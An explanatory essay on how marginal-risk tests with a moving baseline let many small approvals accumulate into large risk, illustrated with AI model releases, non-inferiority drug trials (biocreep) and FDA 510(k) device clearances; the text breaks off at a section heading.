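# How counterfactual tests can erode controls by resetting their own baseline

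## How a counterfactual test works and how its baseline can move

A counterfactual test judges an act by comparing the world with the act to the world without it. For example, a drug agency may ask whether a new medicine works about as well as the one doctors already prescribe. An export office may ask whether a foreign buyer could get an equally good computer somewhere else. A company about to publish an AI model may ask how much the model would help a criminal who already has a search engine. The baseline is the world without the act, and the tolerance is the increase over the baseline that the test accepts as too small to matter.

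A fixed baseline is tied to a stated date or state of the world, such as the products on sale on 1 January 2023, and nobody updates it. Officials reset a moving baseline at each decision, so it includes whatever they have permitted, and whatever anyone else has released, since the previous decision. The choice between the two determines whether many small permissions can add up to a large change. When they do, the result is a baseline ratchet, a sequence in which each permission loosens the baseline for the next and no step tightens it again.

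AI policy has its own terms for the same comparison. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. They distinguish it from absolute risk, the total amount (called total risk from here on). They list several baselines a developer might use: human performance on a task, the state of the world at some earlier time, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The last two change with every release, while the state of the world in a past year such as 2023 stays fixed.

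### Why regulators compare instead of measuring the total

A ban on something anyone can already get places a real burden on honest buyers and sellers, while the person it targets can simply get it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall once copied. If such a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, it adds minimal net risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise finds developers' safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

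Comparison is also easier than estimating absolute risk. The catastrophes that worry AI regulators are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability. Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. For example, an evaluator can find that two chatbots give equally useful answers about pathogens without knowing the yearly chance of a biological attack.

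Older safety fields usually try to assess total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how established standards treat risk as severity combined with likelihood, and decide whether to accept a risk using explicit methods for setting a tolerable level. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds for that decision, and many rely increasingly on marginal risk. Using marginal risk seems sensible for some dangers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends thresholds on the increase in risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one.

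*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. It first estimates each step of a harmful scenario for a world without large language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and only then estimates what the models add. New dangers may lack such a baseline, and the paper acknowledges that there is none for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

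### The erosion argument

The claim that a moving baseline can erode a control rests on four premises.

1. The regulator compares each proposed item with what exists at the time of the decision.
2. An item, once permitted, joins what exists.
3. The regulator accepts some increase over the baseline, or fails to notice some.
4. Nobody reverses a permission.

Each permission can then raise the baseline by as much as the tolerance. The next applicant starts from the raised level, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to add up the increases, so the test alone sets no limit on total risk.

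The conclusion is only that if total risk stays within bounds, something other than the test is keeping it there, such as a shortage of applicants, a technical limit, or a separate cap on the total. It does not imply that total risk will rise, and it leaves open whether a rise would be bad.

Any of the premises can fail, so each is worth checking separately in a real case. The first fails when a regulator compares against a stated date. The second fails when an item goes only to a single supervised laboratory, because it doesn't become available to everyone else. A regulator who can withdraw a product from sale can also lower the baseline again, at least in principle. Withdrawal can't do this for open-weight models, whatever the law provides, because copies are already on other people's machines.

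Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI systems with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They warn that with the second baseline, each model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected across the whole field. Neither work measures such a rise. Both describe a possibility that follows from the procedure, and arithmetic is enough to show its size.

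### A worked example

Suppose a single number measures availability, meaning how much help a person with bad intentions can get from the most useful item they can obtain. Availability today is 100 and the tolerance is 5. One after another, applicants each offer an item that gives exactly as much help as the rule allows.

| Permissions granted at the limit | Moving baseline, tolerance of 5 | Moving baseline, tolerance of 5 percent | Baseline fixed at 100, tolerance of 5 |
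|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 4 | 120 | 122 | 105 |
| 10 | 150 | 163 | 105 |
| 20 | 200 | 265 | 105 |

If availability starts at *B* and the tolerance is *t* points, *n* permissions at the limit raise it to *B* + *nt* under a moving baseline. If the tolerance is instead a fraction *p* of the baseline, they raise it to *B*(1 + *p*)ⁿ. Under a fixed baseline with a tolerance of *t* points, availability reaches only *B* + *t*, however many applicants there are.

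The percentage version is worse because the tolerance itself grows. The first applicant may add 5 points and the tenth almost 8. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The growth is exponential when the tolerance is a percentage and linear when it is a fixed number of points, but it has no upper limit in either case. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute terms because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The growth shown in the table is another reason to use them.

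If somebody applies with an item at 120, the increase of 20 is four times the tolerance, and the regulator refuses. But if applicants submit four items in turn, at 105, 110, 115 and 120, every one passes. Four firms that each improve a little on the best product on sale will produce this sequence without coordinating. Twenty-five permissions that each add only 2 points, less than the limit, also end at 150.

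The fixed baseline has its own drawbacks, which the column of 105s doesn't show. The first applicant uses up the whole 5-point allowance, so a later applicant at 106 is refused even though its item is only 1 point better than one already on the market. Later items at 105 or below still pass, but the measured quantity can't rise any further. Whether that is a good outcome depends on what the quantity is.

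### Why each step gets through

The idea that small choices can produce a large result nobody chose is older than the debate about AI. The usual reference in economics is *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966), which describes how a series of individually rational decisions can change the context of later ones and even destroy alternatives that people would have wanted to keep. Transport is a standard illustration. According to Living Economics, an economics website, if some of the resources that went to cars, highways and air travel had been equally available to railways or other mass transit, consumers might individually have chosen enough train travel to produce a different mix. Consumers never got to choose between the overall mixes because they make only small decisions in the market, and only a government can put the large decision to voters as a single package.

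Kahn's point applies to regulators too, even though an agency is supposed to be able to take the large decision. When it tests every application against a moving baseline, it is in the same position as the consumer. It chooses between 100 and 105, and later between 145 and 150, but never has to choose between 100 and 150.

Philosophers have a harder version, from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), in which one person makes all the decisions and also suffers the consequences. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post on the case, the dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and some of the high ones are excruciating. Each advance earns him $10,000. At every setting he prefers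 the next one up, since it feels the same and pays more. Yet at 1,000 he would gladly hand back all $10 million to have the device off. His preferences are intransitive because he prefers each setting to the one below it but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thought most people resemble this man. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his everyday examples, including one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette and one more pleasant moment of idleness.

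Philosophers disagree about what the man should do. Quinn held that a reasonable plan, made in advance with a correct view of what was coming, still binds him when he reaches the chosen setting and wants to go one further. MacIntosh (2010) argued in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose based on them. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's position suits regulators better than either. In a talk covered by The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), he proposed that a good solution should recommend the next setting whenever the man faces only one choice, but still permit or require him to stop somewhere when he faces a series. He called this condition "non-segmentation". Applied to permissions, it means that a regulator can be right to approve an isolated item at 105 and also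 right to stop a sequence of such items at some level.

The regulator's position is worse than the self-torturer's in two ways. The self-torturer both collects the money and feels the pain, whereas an applicant profits from a permission while the public carries the risk. The self-torturer can also compare all the settings once a week, so he knows how bad things have become. With a moving baseline, an official never has to look back at the starting point, and one who took up the post at 130 may regard 130 as normal.

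Legal scholarship supplies an account of how this works among many people. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision you find appealing materially raises the probability that others will later bring about one you oppose. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, separates several mechanisms, and the relevant one here is what he calls small change tolerance. Voters have limited time and would rather spend it on a few radical proposals than on many slight ones. They may defer to experts on a small matter where they would insist on their own view of a large one. Journalists lose interest too: in his account, reposted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. He compares all this to the frog of the parable,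 which senses changes in temperature and not the temperature itself. (He adds that he has not checked whether real frogs behave this way and does not intend to.)

Small steps don't always go unnoticed. The Volokh Conspiracy gives the example of a tax. If some people will fight any increase, a government may find it easier to go from 20 to 40 percent in one battle than to win ten battles over 2 points each. So the size of the steps matters less when an organised opposition watches each one.

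Volokh also argues that slippery slopes are unlikely in a stylised world of fully rational voters with unlimited time and simple preferences, because a proposal that is unpopular today would still be unpopular after the first step. Unlike most of his examples, a baseline ratchet requires neither inattention nor irrationality. Under a moving baseline, the rule tells the official to consider the change and ignore the level, as the frog does. An alert official who follows the rule exactly will still take availability from 100 to 150.

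### The reply that each step was justified

Critics of slippery slope arguments, Volokh reports, usually answer that it makes no sense to refuse a sound decision now merely because somebody will have to draw a sound distinction later. He takes seriously the loss of useful first steps that people block because they fear the next ones, and calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency. A defender of the moving baseline can similarly argue that each of the ten permissions may have brought a benefit worth more than the 5 points of risk it added, in which case the rise to 150 was the result of ten good decisions.

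This reply is sometimes correct, and a small extension of the example shows when. If every permitted item brings 10 units of benefit and every point of availability above 100 does 1 unit of harm, then each permission does 5 units of harm and brings 10 of benefit. The full series does 50 units of harm and brings 100 of benefit, so there is no good reason to stop it.

Harm may rise faster than availability, though, as the self-torturer's pain does. Suppose the total harm equals the square of the rise above 100, divided by 25. The first five permissions then add 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units of harm, and the sixth adds 11, which is more than its benefit of 10. A regulator who weighed each permission's added harm against its benefit would stop after five, at 125, with a net gain of 25 units. A regulator who checks only that each permission adds no more than 5 points would approve all ten and reach 150,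 where the total harm is 100 and cancels the entire benefit.

Deciding step by step is fine as long as someone measures the harm of each step. A tolerance set in constant units is a problem because it replaces that measurement with a judgment about harm that may have been right at 100 but that nobody has revisited since. A regulator who relies on the reply must therefore estimate how much harm the latest 5 points do at the present level. That requires some knowledge of the total, which the comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

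### Zero tolerance and errors of measurement

The erosion argument fails if the tolerance is zero and measurement is perfect. No permission can then raise the measured quantity, and no number of decisions by the regulator can move the baseline for that quantity.

A comparison with existing products can tighten a control. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as a precedent for marginal risk in other industries. When the state of the art gets safer, the baseline moves in the public's favour, because the next system has to match it. Whether a moving baseline tightens or loosens a control depends on which existing product the regulator picks for the comparison. A transport inspector picks the state of the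 art, while a company that worries about misuse typically looks for the most dangerous thing a criminal can already get.

Because measurement is imperfect, availability can drift upwards even under zero tolerance. Suppose that evaluators' readings miss the true value by up to 3 points in either direction. An item truly at 103 may read as 100 and pass, which raises availability to 103. Mistakes in the other direction don't reverse this. If the evaluators misread a harmless item as dangerous, the regulator refuses it and availability stays at 103. Even unbiased errors therefore push availability upwards over many applications. Statisticians have simulated drift of this general kind for chains of drug trials. In AI, the measurements may well be biased too. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors', and that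 commercial pressure could reinforce both habits.

The words "on the measured quantity" also matter, because two items may earn the same score while one is cheaper, easier to use or easier to modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues for comparison with existing tools but concedes that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. If prompts can still bypass such a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and additional training by outsiders can weaken the safeguards further. A developer's models could therefore become more dangerous from one release to the next even if their release-day scores stayed the same.

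### Self-caused drift and outside drift

Drift is self-caused when the regulator's own permissions move the baseline, as in the examples so far. Outside drift comes from actors or technical change beyond the regulator's reach, and it calls for a different response.

Suppose the regulator's permissions have raised availability from 100 to 115 when a foreign firm releases an item at 140. A domestic applicant then asks permission for an item at 130. If the baseline is fixed at 100, the regulator has to refuse, and anyone who wanted the item at 130 takes the one at 140 instead. The moving baseline gives the better answer here, because refusing achieves little apart from the loss to the applicant.

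Self-caused drift is the difference between current availability and what it would be if the regulator had refused every application. Before the foreign release, availability would have been 100 without the approvals, so the regulator was responsible for all 15 points. After the release, it would be 140 either way, so the earlier permissions no longer affect the present level, though they did make a difference in the meantime. If the regulator next approves an item at 145, self-caused drift is 5 points again and a new ratchet can start from there. An outside release justifies resetting the baseline to 140, but it doesn't justify the tolerance added on top.

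The calculation assumes that the item at 140 is available to people who would use it to do harm. For misuse of AI models, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions: bad actors must know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths may do more harm together than either does alone. These are policy researchers' judgments, not experimental findings, but a regulator would have to check all three conditions before treating 140 as the new baseline.

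It also assumes that the foreign firm would have reached 140 anyway. If the firm's engineers learned from a product that the regulator approved at 115, that approval caused part of the jump.

The two kinds of drift are harder to tell apart when several bodies each control only themselves. Suppose two companies are each willing to go 5 points beyond their rival's best product. The first releases at 105, the other at 110, and the first at 115. After ten releases availability is 150, as in the table, and each company can truthfully report that it only responded to outside drift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether a company's baseline should include its own systems or only those of its competitors, and leaves it open. In this example, leaving its own products out of the baseline doesn't make a company's releases safer, because the rival's products already include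 the earlier increases. The paper also describes a worse possibility, in which companies count the systems they expect competitors to release, and each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Risks that follow the best tool and risks that add up

In the example so far, availability has meant the strength of the best item a person can get. This fits some risks. A forger with one excellent printer, for instance, gains little from a second of the same quality. For such a best-tool risk, a permission matters only if the new item is stronger than everything already available, so the argument from an outsider's release at 140 applies fully.

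Other risks add up with exposure. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the concept of marginal risk using the example of a badly secured laboratory that modifies viruses and has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other careless laboratories do not make this one safer. With ten such laboratories, each with the same independent chance, the risk of at least one pandemic in a month is about 9.6 percent. Williams and colleagues think several AI harms add up in this way. Bad health advice and damage to users' mental health are likely to scale with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a company that drops its protections because a rival has done so exposes more people. They expect the risk of losing control of AI to add up at least as badly, since two models that each carry a 1 percent chance could double the probability, and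 escaped systems might interact. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has caused more fatalities.

The worked example changes when risk is additive. Availability, now better read as total risk, reaches 150 after the regulator permits ten identical items, even with no technical progress. Zero tolerance is no longer a workable safeguard, because every item adds some risk and the regulator would have to refuse them all. An outsider's jump to 140 no longer justifies permitting another item, because the next 5 points are added to the 140.

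A single activity can carry both sorts of risk. Williams and colleagues mention that biosecurity specialists sometimes treat the added risk of one more laboratory as relatively low when several already work with the same virus. That is plausible for the knowledge a laboratory might spread, which is already available, but much less plausible for leaks, because each laboratory adds another building and staff through which the virus could escape.

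Comparison with the rest of the world can go wrong in another way when the individual risks are large. A commenter in the discussion under *Marginal risk is BS* starts from three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance, presumably of causing a disaster. The probability of disaster is 96 percent with two developers and 99.2 percent with all three. Measured against a world that contains the other two, each developer adds only 3.2 points and would pass a test with a 5-point tolerance. All three pass, although any one of them alone would bring an 80 percent chance of disaster. This happens because each developer takes the other two as given, not because a baseline has moved.

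Courts have met this problem in injury cases, where they ordinarily test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, under doctrines that abandon the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm.

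## Drug trials that compare each new treatment with the last one

Moving baselines are unusually well studied in medicine because statisticians can write the test down exactly and simulate long chains of decisions. When a drug already prevents deaths or serious illness, doctors generally consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead, so investigators compare the new drug with the existing one, called the active comparator. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether the new drug is worse than the comparator by more than a preset tolerance, called the non-inferiority margin. Some loss of effect may be acceptable if the new drug has milder side effects or replaces an injection with a pill.

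A slightly worse drug could win approval and become the comparator for the next one, and if this kept happening, doctors could end up prescribing a drug no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, mention that concern among members of the US Congress prompted an official inquiry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, studied how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used non-inferiority trials between 2002 and 2009.

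### A chain of four approvals

Suppose that 50 percent of patients with some infection recover on a placebo and 80 percent on drug A, and that the margin is 10 percentage points. On drug B, 72 percent recover, and B becomes the new comparator. The recovery rate then falls to 64 percent on drug C, 56 percent on D and 48 percent on E. Each drug is 8 points worse than the one before, which is within the margin, yet E is worse than the placebo. If every drug had been compared with A, the regulator would have refused C.

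A margin can also be a share of the comparator's effect. If each new drug must keep at least half of its predecessor's advantage over placebo, A's advantage of 30 points can shrink to 15, then 7.5, then less than 4. The advantage never reaches zero, so no drug in this chain is worse than placebo, but the later ones do almost nothing.

In both chains, a drug passes whenever its true effect lies within the margin. Real trials are much stricter, because the whole 95 percent confidence interval around the result must lie on the right side of the margin. A drug that is truly 10 points worse passes only 2.5 percent of the time. If each trial is large enough to give an equally good drug a 90 percent chance of passing, a drug 8 points worse passes about one time in ten, and the chance that B, C, D and E all pass is about 1 in 12,000. A drug 4 points worse passes about half the time, but it takes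 eight such steps to get from 80 percent to 48, and the chance that all eight pass is about 1 in 300.

This protection depends on how carefully investigators run the trial. If patients switch between the two drugs, the groups become more alike, and a worse drug looks closer to the comparator than it is. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when only 10 percent of participants cross over, the 2.5 percent chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise to between 8 and 10 percent under the usual method of analysis. In an ordinary trial, carelessness tends to hide a real benefit, which hurts the applicant, but in a non-inferiority trial it helps the applicant.

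### How uncertainty adds up along the chain

The comparator's effect is also uncertain, and a correct analysis has to account for that uncertainty. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) gives a real example from lung cancer. A placebo-controlled trial had established the chemotherapy docetaxel with an estimated hazard ratio of 1.78 (95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.86), meaning that patients on placebo had the event the trial counted at 1.78 times the rate of patients on docetaxel. Investigators later tested the drug pemetrexed against docetaxel.

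If the figure of 1.78 were exact, pemetrexed would beat placebo as long as its own hazard ratio, with docetaxel patients now in the place of the placebo group, was above 1/1.78, or 0.56. That would permit a large loss. Suppose instead that pemetrexed must keep half of docetaxel's effect. On a logarithmic scale, the requirement is

θ(new drug over standard) + ½ θ(standard over placebo) > 0,

with the whole confidence interval for the sum above zero. Once the analysis includes the error in both terms, pemetrexed needs an observed ratio of at least 1.01 in a trial with 400 events. In other words, it has to look very slightly better than docetaxel to count as no worse. A more conservative method, which takes the pessimistic end of the interval for docetaxel, would demand more than 1.14.

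If pemetrexed then became the comparator, its estimated effect over placebo would include the error from both trials. Each further trial in the chain adds more error, which makes the test stricter. The percentage tolerance in the previous section's example did not become stricter with each comparison.

### What happened in simulated chains

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of eleven trials, one against placebo followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The first drug had a true hazard ratio of 1.5. They drew the later drugs at random from populations that were, on average, as good as the first drug, slightly worse or much worse. Each later drug had to keep half the effect of its comparator, which was normally the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. They counted a drug as ineffective if its true hazard ratio was 1.10 or less, and as harmful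 if it was below 1.

The table gives the highest rates found in any setting, all from small trials that stopped after 100 events. Each figure is the percentage of series in which at least one such drug was approved.

| Condition | Ineffective drug approved | Harmful drug approved |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Effects vary at random from trial to trial | 13.3 | 3.1 |
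| Effects decline steadily | 16.3 | 4.9 |
| Effects decline, and new drugs average slightly or clearly below the current standard | 23.3 | 18.8 |
| As above, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparator | 44.0 | 35.9 |

With constant effects, the rate in most settings was far below the maximum. If new drugs averaged a ratio of 1.36, somewhat worse than the first drug, ineffective ones got through in at most 0.6 percent of series. The 6 percent figure arose only when new drugs were much worse, averaging 1.17, and it fell to 1 percent when the trials ran to 500 events. The standard also didn't usually get steadily worse. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the standard's true effect went up and down from one trial to the next, and drugs approved late in a series were about as good as those approved early.

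The steady-decline scenario assumes that the drugs work only in some patients, and that the share of such patients in the trials falls from 95 to 45 percent because people who respond to an existing drug stop volunteering. Larger trials helped much less here, because they only make the comparison with the previous drug more precise, and that drug no longer works as well as its record suggests. Even with 500 events, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 10.2 percent of series.

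Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that changes in the comparator's effect are the largest potential source of biocreep, but their simulations suggest that the supply of new drugs matters at least as much. Under the same steady decline in effect, an ineffective drug was approved in none of the series when candidates clustered tightly around a fixed ratio of 1.36, but in 23.3 percent when they clustered slightly below the standard at the time. Candidates would cluster this way if developers kept modifying the current drug to reduce its side effects and lost a little efficacy each time. The simulations included this clustering only together with declining effects, so they don't show how much drift it would cause alone.

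Series that later approved an ineffective drug also tended to start with a lucky first trial, one that overestimated the drug's effect. In one setting with declining effects, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.93 in those series and 1.74 in the others, although the true ratio was set at about 1.5. An inflated first estimate makes every later drug look better against placebo than it is. Only 19 of the 1,000 series in this setting failed in this way, so the averages are rough.

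### Whether the choice of comparator matters

Choosing the comparator to favor an ineffective drug made almost no difference when Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested it with constant effects. In one version the comparator was the approved drug with the best estimated effect, and in the other it was whichever approved drug gave an ineffective new drug the best chance of approval. Under both policies, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6.0 percent of series. When a new drug must keep half of the comparator's effect, a weak comparator allows only a small loss. A comparator with a high estimated effect allows a larger loss, but it is also more likely to be a good drug and therefore hard to match.

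In *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, however, Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) found that the risk of bio-creep may be great even when the standard drug's effect stays constant. They also found that the risk depends on how investigators select the comparator, on the non-inferiority margin, and on bias in the estimate of the comparator's effect.

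The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define failure differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that do roughly nothing, while Odem-Davis and Fleming counted drugs that fall meaningfully short of an effective one, such as a new antibiotic for pneumonia that works less well than the best existing antibiotic. The second standard is the relevant one for a patient with pneumonia, because an antibiotic can easily beat a placebo and still lead to more deaths if doctors use it in place of a better one. Drift down to the level of placebo is rare in simulations with constant effects and sound statistics, but a smaller, still serious loss of effectiveness is much easier to produce, and the choice of comparator affects that loss.

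### Comparators that lose their effect

The constancy assumption is that an old drug works as well now as it did in its original trials. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists ways it can fail, including better accompanying care, changes in the causes or diagnosis of a disease, and changes in the dose doctors use. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over placebo may be smaller now than in its last placebo-controlled trial.

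This is also outside drift, but the foreign release in the previous section gave the regulator a reason to reset the baseline. Here the regulator needs to update the estimate and often can't, because the direct way to do so is to give patients a placebo. Keeping the same comparator for decades doesn't guarantee a fixed baseline either, because the same dose of the same drug can become less effective. Drug Discovery Trends, a trade publication, reports that FDA has encouraged companies to test against a gold-standard drug instead of another recent one, and points out that bacteria may since have become resistant to it. If 40 percent of the patients in a trial carry a strain that resists the old antibiotic but not the new one, the new one can pass without being as effective as it appears.

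### Evidence from real trials

Gladstone and Vach collected 174 non-inferiority trials, 62 from trial registers and 112 from four leading medical journals, to estimate how often a treatment that passes is worse than its comparator. Because nobody knows the true effects, they simulated each trial 10,000 times using its actual margin and size. Their main scenario assumed that 69 percent of the new treatments entering such trials are worse than the comparator. Under that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56 percent chance of being worse. On average, the trials reduced the proportion of worse treatments from 69 percent among those entering to 52 percent among those passing.

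The 56 percent figure describes how weakly the margins filter out worse treatments, not a measured decline in medicine. It also depends heavily on how many new treatments are assumed to be worse to begin with. If half are, only 36 percent of those that pass are worse. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that the evidence favours this milder scenario. Soonawala and colleagues analysed 170 published trials and found an average difference between new and old treatments of about zero. Gladstone and Vach's own earlier study of registered trials found the same.

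An average of zero is good evidence against general biocreep. If new treatments are typically as good as old ones, and the trials reject more of the bad ones than the good ones, then those that pass should be slightly better on average than their comparators. But the averages cover all of medicine and could hide a decline in one specialty. They also compare new treatments with old ones, so they can't show whether a whole class of drugs is losing its advantage over placebo. The margins varied a good deal by field. The median chance that a passing treatment was worse, still assuming 69 percent at entry, was 40 percent in cancer trials but 63 percent in psychiatry and diabetes. Trials that counted deaths had stricter margins, with a median chance of 41 percent, compared with 58 percent in the other trials.

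### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators try to prevent biocreep by tying the margin to placebo. FDA's final guidance on when and how companies may use the design is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). According to Gladstone and Vach, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) work with two limits and apply the narrower one. M1 is based on the comparator's effect over placebo and is meant to preserve part of that effect, typically at least half. M2 is the largest loss that doctors would find acceptable given the new drug's other advantages. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* adds that international and European guidelines recommend basing the margin mainly on earlier placebo-controlled trials under similar conditions.

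The comparator can therefore change while placebo remains the reference point. In the chain above, an analyst who wants to test C against B has to estimate how much better B is than a placebo. B was never tested against a placebo, so the estimate has to combine B's trial against A with A's trial against placebo, and include the errors of both. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on preventing migraine, where several similar drugs now compete, likewise recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials and not only on a later head-to-head result.

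EMA has also suggested including a placebo group wherever possible, according to *Through the looking glass*. Such a group would show directly whether both drugs still work, but it may be unethical when existing treatment saves lives.

Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend using the best available treatment as the standard. Like the European transport rule described earlier, this baseline moves only when something better arrives. But investigators need to know which treatment is best, and they may have no trials that compare the candidates directly. Gladstone and Vach would add a third limit, narrow enough that even if 69 percent of the treatments entering trials were worse, fewer than half of those that passed would be. They calculate that trials of feasible size could meet this limit, often needing around 600 patients to give an equally good treatment an 80 percent chance of passing.

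Many investigators do not explain their margins well enough for a reader to check any of this. In a review of major medical journals, *Non-inferiority trials: are they inferior?*, more than half of the articles gave no justification for the margin, and very few mentioned preserving the effect the standard treatment had shown in earlier trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that comparisons between manufacturers' stents or valves often allowed the new device a relative increase in bad outcomes of more than 50 percent. It warns of biocreep if each generation of devices is compared only with the one before it.

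## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market by comparison with an earlier device, often without a trial on patients. The manufacturer has to show FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. Once FDA clears the new device, it can serve as the predicate for another. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that about 98 percent of the devices that need review before sale go this way. In fiscal year 2013, FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 approvals under the stricter alternative, premarket approval. Researchers can trace real chains of devices through FDA's records, whereas the evidence on biocreep in drugs comes mainly from simulations.

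### How the 510(k) route works

In the Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976, Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes, for example, are in class I, and infusion pumps are in class II. Class III covers high-risk devices and those FDA has not yet classified. Congress intended class II devices to meet performance standards written by FDA, and class III devices to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data. New types of device would start in class III.

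Congress made an exception for a new device substantially equivalent to one already on sale in 1976. According to Shapiro, Congress didn't want companies already selling such devices to gain an advantage over newcomers while FDA sorted the old products into classes. It expected the exception to be minor and temporary. But the sorting took 14 years, and FDA issued few of the performance standards, so comparison became the main method of review.

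In 1990 Congress wrote FDA's working definition of substantial equivalence into law and dropped the requirement that every device be traceable to one sold before the 1976 law. That requirement had not worked as a fixed baseline, because a chain of clearances leading back to 1976 was enough to meet it, and nobody had to compare the newest device directly with the oldest.

FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance document, describes the current test, which has these steps:

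1. The manufacturer proposes a predicate and notifies FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the new device.
2. FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use.
3. FDA checks whether they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source.
4. If the characteristics differ, FDA decides whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the device isn't substantially equivalent.
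5. If they don't, FDA reviews the test methods and data to decide whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that FDA has moved from class III to a lower class, or one that FDA has cleared through 510(k). This last option allows long chains of predicates. The law excludes a device that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that a device recalled voluntarily by its maker remains eligible.

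### What the comparison leaves out

A counterfactual test would compare the device with what patients would get if FDA refused it, which might be an older implant, an operation without an implant, or no treatment. Under the 510(k) test, the device only has to match a product that the manufacturer has chosen. If surgeons have stopped using that product because something better became available, a new device can match it and still be worse than what patients would otherwise get.

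Clearing safer devices doesn't make the test harder to pass, either. Suppose FDA has cleared three devices for the same use, and they cause complications in 4, 8 and 12 percent of patients. A manufacturer that picks the third as its predicate only has to match 12 percent. If FDA then clears a fourth device with a rate of 2 percent, the manufacturer can still pick the third. Under the European transport rule described earlier, which requires a new system to be as good as the state of the art, the fourth device would have become the standard.

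On paper the tolerance is zero, because the new device must be as safe and effective as its predicate. Drift therefore has to come from measurement errors or from properties that nobody measures. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* gives an example of an unmeasured property. In guidance issued in 1999, FDA asked manufacturers of surgical mesh for the mesh's tensile strength and bursting pressure. FDA didn't ask how the material holds up under repeated loading, which matters for an implant in a moving body.

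### From a freezing device to a surgical robot

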